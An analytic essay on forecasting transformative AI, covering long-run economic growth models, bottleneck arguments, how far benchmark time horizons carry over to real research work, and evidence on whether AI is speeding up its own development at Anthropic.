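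If Hanson is right, a new mode might be visible before it changes the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Perhaps science was an early sign of industrial growth. AI companies' revenue is now growing far faster than the economy, but fast growth in one industry is weak evidence of a new mode. Hanson also observed that activities that grow faster than the economy almost always slow down once the economy's size limits them.

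### Faster-than-exponential growth

The same history can also be described as one smooth acceleration, as David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His estimates of world output start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 prices, and end at $74 trillion in 2019.

In ordinary exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. In Roodman's model the percentage itself rises as the economy gets larger. Leaving out random shocks, if Y is output, the amount it grows by each year is:

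growth in output = a × Y^(1 + b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = a × Y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant. If b is 0.5, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples.

Suppose the economy starts at 3% a year with b at 0.5. Output takes 33 years to quadruple, by which time it is growing at 6% a year. The next quadrupling takes half as long, about 17 years, and the one after that about eight. These times add up to only 67 years, however many quadruplings we count, so output becomes infinite after 67 years. In general:

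years until infinite output = 1 / (b × g)

This follows from the first equation, which makes Y^(−b) fall by a × b every year. Output becomes infinite when Y^(−b) reaches zero.

The date is sensitive to both the growth rate and b. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts estimates from De Long's figures that b is between 0.5 and 0.75. The wait is 33 years if growth is 4% and b is 0.75, but 100 years if growth is 2% and b is 0.5.

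Roodman added random shocks to his model, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and ran 10,000 simulations forward from 2019. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That is much earlier than the 2093 we get by adding 67 years to 2026, because he fitted the model to 12,000 years of history and not just to the current growth rate. With b at 0.5, output could become infinite in 2047 only if it was already growing by about 7% a year in 2019, which is about twice the actual rate.

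The range of 16 years also assumes that the model is correct. Roodman's simulations starting in 10,000 BC show how much luck could matter even if it is. Their median date for infinite output was AD 1527, but in a sample of 20, one economy took off before 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000.

### What an infinite forecast means

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

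No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a model that predicts infinite output must become inaccurate before that point. The model leaves out limits that hardly matter when growth is slow but matter a great deal when it is fast. For example, it assumes that new ideas spread across the world immediately. Firms take years to adopt a new idea, so growth could become very fast but never infinite.

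Energy and natural resources are another limit. When Roodman added resources that the economy could use up, output in his simulation exploded and then collapsed. He warns against taking that scenario literally, because people would respond to shortages, but it shows that past acceleration is compatible with a crash as well as a boom.

The equation doesn't show when these limits will start to matter. They might cap growth at 5% a year or at 500%, and only the second would be a transformation comparable to the industrial revolution.

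### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is that more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer developed this theory in 1993.

It depends on the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of most goods. Millions of people can use the same design for a drill, even though only one builder can use each drill at a time. One discovery can therefore make the whole economy more productive.

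In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now four units a year. The next generation adds four units to each, making six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. The generation after that adds 36 units to each, making 42, and output rises to 42 × 42 = 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

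Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and higher output mainly led to larger populations. Over the last century or so, people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. Ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to many more people who can come up with them. This explains why growth could accelerate for thousands of years and then stop accelerating.

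AI might replace the missing people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year, if machines can replace workers very effectively. An economy could then turn output into more AI workers, which would produce more output. A child takes about twenty years to become a worker, but a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips.

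Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached similar results in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife-edge" assumption about returns to investment. In these models, once AI does all the work, output depends only on things the economy can make more of, such as machines and computers. Growth then accelerates without limit if doubling all of them more than doubles output, but eventually slows if output less than doubles.

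The objection is right that small differences matter. Suppose doubling every machine and AI worker would double output, and the extra research also makes everything 10% more productive. Output then rises 2.2-fold, and growth accelerates. But if shortages of land and energy mean the extra machines and workers raise output only 1.8-fold, the total increase with the research gain is 1.98-fold, and growth slows. Still, any increase above twofold is enough for explosive growth in this example, and only perfectly steady growth requires an exact value. Nobody has measured whether an economy of AI workers would be above or below that threshold.

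### Unreliable ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other sources, including archaeological datasets that he thinks economists hadn't used, mostly didn't show a clear acceleration before modern times.

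Small errors in these figures can make an acceleration look like a slowdown. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 450 million in 1500. If there were 200 million in AD 1, the population doubled every 1,770 years before then and every 1,280 years afterward. If there were 300 million, it doubled every 1,600 years before and every 2,560 years afterward.

Garfinkel concluded that the evidence fits a one-off change around the industrial revolution at least as well as it fits a long acceleration. A one-off change gives much less reason to expect another.

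Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also thought smooth acceleration was the simpler theory, since a series of separate growth modes has more numbers to adjust and so can fit almost any history.

Roodman's own tests give some support to the idea of separate growth modes. When he fitted his model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded more than 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution looks like more than a normal fluctuation around a smooth trend.

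The dispute matters more for forecasts than for estimates of how large past changes were. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks nobody disputes that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than before it. If growth sped up because a new growth mode began, another might begin too, but it could do so at any time. A forecaster who rejects the smooth curve therefore can't use the date extrapolated from it.

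### A century without acceleration

Growth in rich countries has been too steady to fit either model well. AI Impacts found that world growth fell well behind its long-run trend during the 20th century and has slowed over the last 50 years. Output was lower than Roodman's model predicts at every point he tested from 1990 onward.

The gap has widened since he published. His fitted curve implies that output should have risen by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. At 3% a year, close to the actual rate, it would have risen by less than a quarter. Hanson's preferred model also predicts faster growth than has occurred. It treats industry as still taking over from farming, with growth rising towards about 12% a year, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

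People who expect an AI explosion can reply that growth has been steady because birth rates fell, and that AI would remove that obstacle. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but anyone who makes it has to accept that growth stopped following the long-run curve about a century ago, so they can't extend the curve to find a date. They need a separate forecast of when AI will be able to replace researchers, based on time horizons and other evidence about AI itself.

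Computers have automated a great deal of work since 1950, but American growth has not accelerated. If AI continues that process, it may not accelerate growth either.

### Weak links

Jones thinks the tasks that still need people will probably limit the gains from automation for some time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can do calculations instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

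With his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, he worked out how much this matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that went to the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. σ would be zero if every product needed tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 or more, infinite productivity at even one task makes total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3.

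| What machines do with infinite productivity | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except the last 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At the value of σ they prefer, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger. This estimate leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If the third of the economy's resources used for cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the economy would be almost 80% larger. The result depends even more on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

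Their full model also lets automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. They calibrated it in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If it makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in about 2060. That happens only once machines have taken over the last tasks. If machines can never do 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

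The paper's historical estimates make its theory more convincing. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less after that. The machines already in use would have kept improving, but the tasks still done by people would have held the economy back. This explains how rapid progress in computers could coexist with steady overall growth.

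But they estimated how quickly businesses automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT's rates were twice the true ones, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The share of lost growth also depends on σ, and ranges from 57% to more than 100% with other values.

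The forecasts have also changed from draft to draft. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes an early draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. By July, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) quoted growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones will consider.

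They therefore disagree mainly about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the hardest tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees with him that AI will keep improving rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate eventually. The weak-links argument gives good reason to expect a delay after AI masters cognitive work, especially while physical jobs still need people. But it doesn't rule out a later growth explosion, and it is much weaker if AI researchers can design robots that do the remaining jobs.

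Hanson's estimates also suggest that bottlenecks can slow a transition. He found that farming mostly replaced foraging and quickly came to dominate growth. The shift from farming to industry was more gradual because the two helped each other. A transition to an AI economy that still depended on human workers would probably look more like the shift to industry.

### Two cases and no date

Two past accelerations show that the growth rate can increase more than a hundredfold. A forecaster who rules out another acceleration simply because growth has been steady for a century would have wrongly ruled one out in 1700. Davidson similarly argues that because growth has sped up greatly over history and we don't fully understand why, we should give some probability to its happening again.

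That probability depends almost entirely on whether we count years or doublings of world output. Two accelerations in two million years give a chance of about 1 in 40,000 over the next 23 years. But world output has doubled only about 24 times in those two million years, and at 3% growth a year it will double again in the next 23. Two accelerations in 24 doublings give a chance of about 1 in 12 over the same 23 years. Counting doublings seems more sensible if larger economies produce more ideas, but two accelerations are too few to show which method is right.

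People have also extended the long-run curve to find a date several times, with very different results.

| Forecast or fitted curve | Data | Date of infinite population or output |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | World population since AD 1 | November 2026 |
| Hanson's comparison curve | World output over two million years | 2004 |
| AI Impacts | World output from 1300 to 1950 | Late 20th century |
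| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047, plus or minus 16 years |

Two of the four dates, 2004 and the late 20th century, have passed without an explosion. Hanson and AI Impacts fitted their curves only to describe the past, so their dates weren't failed predictions, but they show how little the date from such a curve can be trusted.

None of these curves contains any information about AI, although Roodman thinks AI is the most likely cause of another acceleration. The growth record is more useful for estimating how large AGI's effects could be than for predicting when AGI will arrive. It is a reason to take growth far above today's 3% seriously, and the weak-links argument is a reason to expect that growth some years after AGI arrives.

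## Whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work

Forecasters can't get a date for AGI from the long record of economic growth, so they look at AI itself. The earliest dates come from extending trends on tasks that a computer can mark. But much valuable work is open-ended, takes months to judge, or depends on knowing a particular workplace. If AI improves at such work as fast as on tests, these dates are only modestly too early, but if it improves more slowly, they could be wrong by many years.

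### How test tasks differ from jobs

METR has itself listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes several:

- A program has to be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much it calls for value judgements.
- The AI never has to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
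- Few tasks heavily punish mistakes.

Timothy Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

In software, work can pass a test and still not be good enough. The benchmark SWE-bench gives models real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. Human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed, because the code was poor or broke project conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). That page is a brief secondhand summary. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so not all of the shortfall is specific to AI.

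A stricter standard for success can eliminate a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the solutions that pass the tests at every task length, the model's success rate could never exceed 50%, so it would have no 80% time horizon.

AI has become much more successful at real research tasks as its time horizon has grown, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from METR's graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. It is harder to tell whether success on real tasks is growing at the same rate as the time horizon.

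### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. They included tasks that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review.

METR researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

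A program can't easily mark the design of an evaluation or a philosophical argument. Researchers may have to build and run an evaluation before they know whether it measures anything worth knowing, and a philosophical argument has no answer key. Companies therefore can't train a model on millions of automatically marked attempts at these tasks, as they can with mathematics problems.

However, the models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so the first useful design might come in a few months or in several years. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

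METR's staff are also demanding judges, because they know which evaluations they already have and what they still need. A capable outside researcher might struggle to design something useful too. Comparing the models with such a person would help separate poor judgement from a lack of inside knowledge.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

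### Real research tasks at OpenAI

METR's judgement tasks are still tests. OpenAI published figures two days earlier on how often its agents complete real research tasks from its staff. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates the share that agents complete on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
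| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The categories overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
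|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs and serves models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't explain this order. Agents do worst at writing the software that serves models, even though a program can test much of it, and they do fairly well at communication, which has no automatic test. Task length may be part of the reason, since answering a question usually takes less time than building infrastructure. The low score for building environments fits METR's finding that models are poor at designing evaluations.

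OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing what to investigate and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. According to TechRadar, AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. One specialist in pretraining believed he had a better sense than AI of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

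### Naam's comparison

On 21 November, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these results with the benchmark trends. He took Google's figures from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a published document describing the model. The benchmark trend implied that AI could complete, with 80% success, tasks 33 times as long as it could at OpenAI and 41 times as long as it could at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied tasks 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

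The numerators in these ratios are estimates, which Naam gets by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. For the ratios of 33 and 41, he matches the scores to the models in question. When he instead reconstructs the frontier on 1 September, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

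The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high. Benjamin Todd reports that the best model had an 80% horizon of three hours in April. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would have grown to seven or eight hours by September. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same 12 and 9 minutes, they imply horizons of six to seven hours, which are much closer to METR's own measurements.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. On the logistic curve METR uses, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a constant proportion. OpenAI's two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October the success rate was 46% for the shorter group and 35% for the longer one. These rates give odds of 0.85 and 0.54, a cut of 37% per doubling. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives the horizons below.

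| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18.7 months |

Sixteen minutes is close to Naam's figure. The curve also gives some support to his claim that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly at OpenAI than the forecasts predicted. But at 50% success, the horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months.

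The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because it lies far outside the range of task lengths used to calculate it. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, with a doubling time of about six months. Worse results on long tasks would have made the AI look better at short ones. Success rates on tasks of ten to thirty minutes would be much better evidence.

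### Whether an hour means the same thing

METR and OpenAI both measure tasks in hours of human work, but those hours may not be equivalent. METR compares AI with a capable newcomer to a project, while the people who assign tasks at OpenAI usually know the code and why their colleagues wrote it that way. If OpenAI's estimates assume this knowledge, a newcomer would take longer. If a newcomer needed four times as long, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 48 minutes by METR's method, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about eightfold.

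Some real tasks may also be impossible, or too vague to complete without asking questions, a criticism Naam says he received. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones in October, and the fitted 80% horizon would double to just over half an hour. Together with the correction for newcomers, this would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about fourfold. Both corrections use invented numbers, but they show that differences in measurement could account for much of the gap.

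Changes in the mix of tasks can also distort measurements of growth. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% success on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If easy tasks fall from 80% to 40% of the total because staff now trust agents with harder work, the overall success rate stays at 50%. OpenAI's figures group tasks by length, which removes part of this effect, but a four-hour task in October may still have been harder than a four-hour task in March.

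Other critics told Naam that the ECI may not be the right index for his comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Part of his reply to the second point is a complaint that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic applies to tasks that are easy to measure. The finding therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents also do better at work that is hard to check.

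The gap might be wider outside AI companies. OpenAI's researchers work almost entirely on computers and know how to use agents well. Remote freelancers also do all their work on computers, yet in April MIT FutureTech cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of their projects.

### Whatever can be measured becomes a target

One general reason to expect tests to overstate progress is that AI improves faster at skills researchers can score automatically. Companies can train models on similar tasks and choose the methods that raise the score. They can't do this for skills nobody can score, such as noticing that a colleague has asked the wrong question. The tasks AI has yet to master therefore tend to be harder to measure, and AI will probably master them more slowly than its past progress on benchmarks suggests.

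A model's test scores can improve more than its ability even if nobody cheats or trains it on the test questions. A student who practises past papers learns some of the subject as well as how to pass exams, but their marks usually improve more than their understanding does. Most software companies would want to hire a person with a leading model's programming scores. They can infer less about the model from the same scores, because skills that usually come together in people can develop separately in AI.

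Epoch AI similarly warns that the speed-up it found in AI progress may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

People who expect AGI soon reply that AI has also been getting better at the remaining tasks. Andrej Karpathy found coding agents useful within weeks of dismissing them, OpenAI's agents have improved quickly at real research tasks, and models have become better at designing evaluations. Training on checkable problems may teach general habits, such as planning and looking for errors, that also help with work a computer can't grade.

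They can also object that sceptics can always name another gap. Once someone measures a missing skill, it becomes a benchmark and companies train for it, so only unmeasured skills remain on the list. To make a testable claim, a sceptic has to say in advance which skill will still be missing and how anyone could tell.

The reply is strongest for software, because most of the weaknesses that AI has overcome were in programming, where companies have plenty of problems with checkable answers. There is much less evidence from work that is harder to check. METR's two grades for evaluation design are some of the best available. They show improvement, but can't show whether it is as fast as the improvement on tests.

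### A constant gap and a widening gap

The effect on forecasts depends less on how large the gap is than on whether it is growing. Suppose AI can always complete test tasks that are G times as long as the real tasks it can complete. Its horizon on real work then doubles as fast as its horizon on tests and reaches any given length after a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(G)

| Gap | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
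|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 14 months |
| 33-fold | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133-fold | 25 months | 49 months |

Even Naam's largest ratio for OpenAI would add only about two years to a forecast that assumes the fast pace. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 based on METR's trend could accept that ratio and still expect AGI around 2030.

A widening gap changes the rate of progress on real work as well as the starting point. If the gap itself keeps doubling, the doubling times are related like this:

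1 / (doubling time on real work) = 1 / (doubling time on tests) − 1 / (doubling time of the gap)

If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every 12, the horizon on real work doubles every 5.1 months. If the gap also doubled every 3.6 months, AI would stop improving at real work while its test results kept rising.

The next table applies both possibilities to the horizons fitted to OpenAI's figures. The targets are again month-long tasks (160 hours) and year-long ones (2,000 hours).

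| Tasks | Starting horizon | Doubling time | 160-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success | 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success, constant gap | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 3.6 months | August 2028 | September 2029 |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success, widening gap | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |
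| METR's tests, 80% success | 3 hours, April 2026 | 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success, constant gap | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2029 | August 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success, widening gap | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 18.7 months | 2041 | 2046 |

A constant gap between performance on tests and on ordinary work delays 50% success on both month-long and year-long tasks by 16 months. A widening gap delays it by 25 months for month-long tasks and 30 months for year-long ones. Even with these delays, all of the dates fall by 2030.

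At 80% success, the same data from OpenAI can support a forecast of 2030 or 2046. The later date depends on a doubling time of almost 19 months, which would fall to about six if one success rate were three percentage points lower. That makes 2046 too sensitive to that one figure to use as a forecast, but nobody can rule it out yet, because seven months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether the gap is really widening.

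The success rate an AI needs to be useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task, and a person checks the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. If checking takes ten minutes and the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends 2 hours 10 minutes on average instead of four hours. If checking takes three hours, the person spends five hours on average, longer than doing the task alone. Even at 80% success, they would save only 12 minutes. A 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI becomes useful for programming that has good automated tests. For work that is slow to judge, AI needs a much higher success rate, and the evidence on how fast it is improving is weakest there.

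## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Forecasters who extrapolate a date for AGI assume that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. That pace could rise if AI does more of the research that improves AI, and some forecasters think this is already happening at Anthropic.

If they are right, electricity and steam become weaker guides to AI. People did nearly all the research that improved steam engines and electric motors, so a better motor did little to speed up development of the next one. Computers are a partial exception, because engineers have used them for decades to design new chips. Chips improved very fast, but this feedback never led to runaway progress, because people still did most of the thinking and each generation was harder to develop than the last. The effect of a research feedback loop on forecasts therefore depends on how strong the loop is.

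### How the loop works and what keeps it going

The loop has four steps:

1. A company trains an AI system and gives it to its own researchers.
2. The system writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, so research goes faster.
3. The company uses the extra progress to train a better system sooner than it otherwise could.
4. The better system does a larger share of the research, and the company goes round again.

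If AI takes over enough of the work of developing AI, the result is a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and says the company has not reached it. But AI can start speeding up its own development much earlier, while people still direct the work.

The speedup could become very large if AI matched the best researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances in AI. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

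The loop keeps accelerating only if each improvement yields more research progress than the next one costs. In a simple version, m is how many times faster research goes after AI's ability doubles, and c is how many times as much research the next doubling needs:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × c ÷ m

If m is larger than c, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The values in the table are invented, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

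| Research speed after each doubling (m) | Research needed for the next doubling (c) | Months for four successive doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 33 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | 53 months |
| Unchanged (no loop) | 1.5 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 98 months |

When m is 1.4, the loop is too weak to sustain itself and progress gradually slows, but four doublings still take little more than half as long as they would with no loop. AI can therefore make a company much faster without bringing it close to an explosion, so a measured speed-up doesn't by itself show that the condition holds.

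Several things could keep m low. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for experiments to run, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. The shortages of chips and real-world data that Erdil expects would have a similar effect. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Doubling that number would achieve little if the new agents had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

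METR's staff had expected that, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, a company would need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to develop AI much faster. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster") gives this reasoning in a German translation of METR's assessment.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

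Anthropic had promised to take extra precautions once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim, as Rodriguez recounts.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

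The main figure METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on the index and other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

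The estimated speed-up depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's estimate is higher because it added data from newer models, Infobae explains. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the newer models rule this out.

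Toby Ord still thinks the jump matters. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. With that gain allowed for, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before, Rodriguez reports. To explain the difference between 1.9 and 1.4, the one-off gain would have to equal roughly half a year of progress at the old rate.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

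The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other developers instead of with Anthropic's earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the extra speed should disappear once it has caught up.

Progress across the industry also sped up by a similar amount in early 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. AI could do little research of its own then, so a new training method can evidently produce a speed-up as large as Anthropic's without any feedback loop. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show how much a feedback loop contributed to the latest speed-up.

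Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warns the acceleration on easily graded tasks may not extend to "messy" ones. Test scores could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes that AI's progress on mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

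### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of them could have kept it going so long. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, but calls that number very uncertain.

Progress sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Rodriguez cites this timing as evidence that AI contributed. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the late-2025 speedup. If they did, the timing is weak evidence of AI's role, and the case that AI is speeding up its own development depends on what has happened since.

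In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

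Other methods give much lower figures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12 times |
| Kwa, from code merged in the second quarter of 2026 | An Anthropic researcher's total output | More than 2 times |
| METR's survey, spring 2026 | Speed of work | 3 times |
| METR's survey, spring 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
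| Tadepalli, from OpenAI's survey | Research speed compared with having GPT-5.2 | About 1.3 times |

Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but he found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, which would overstate AI's effect if agents write more lines than people would for the same job. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

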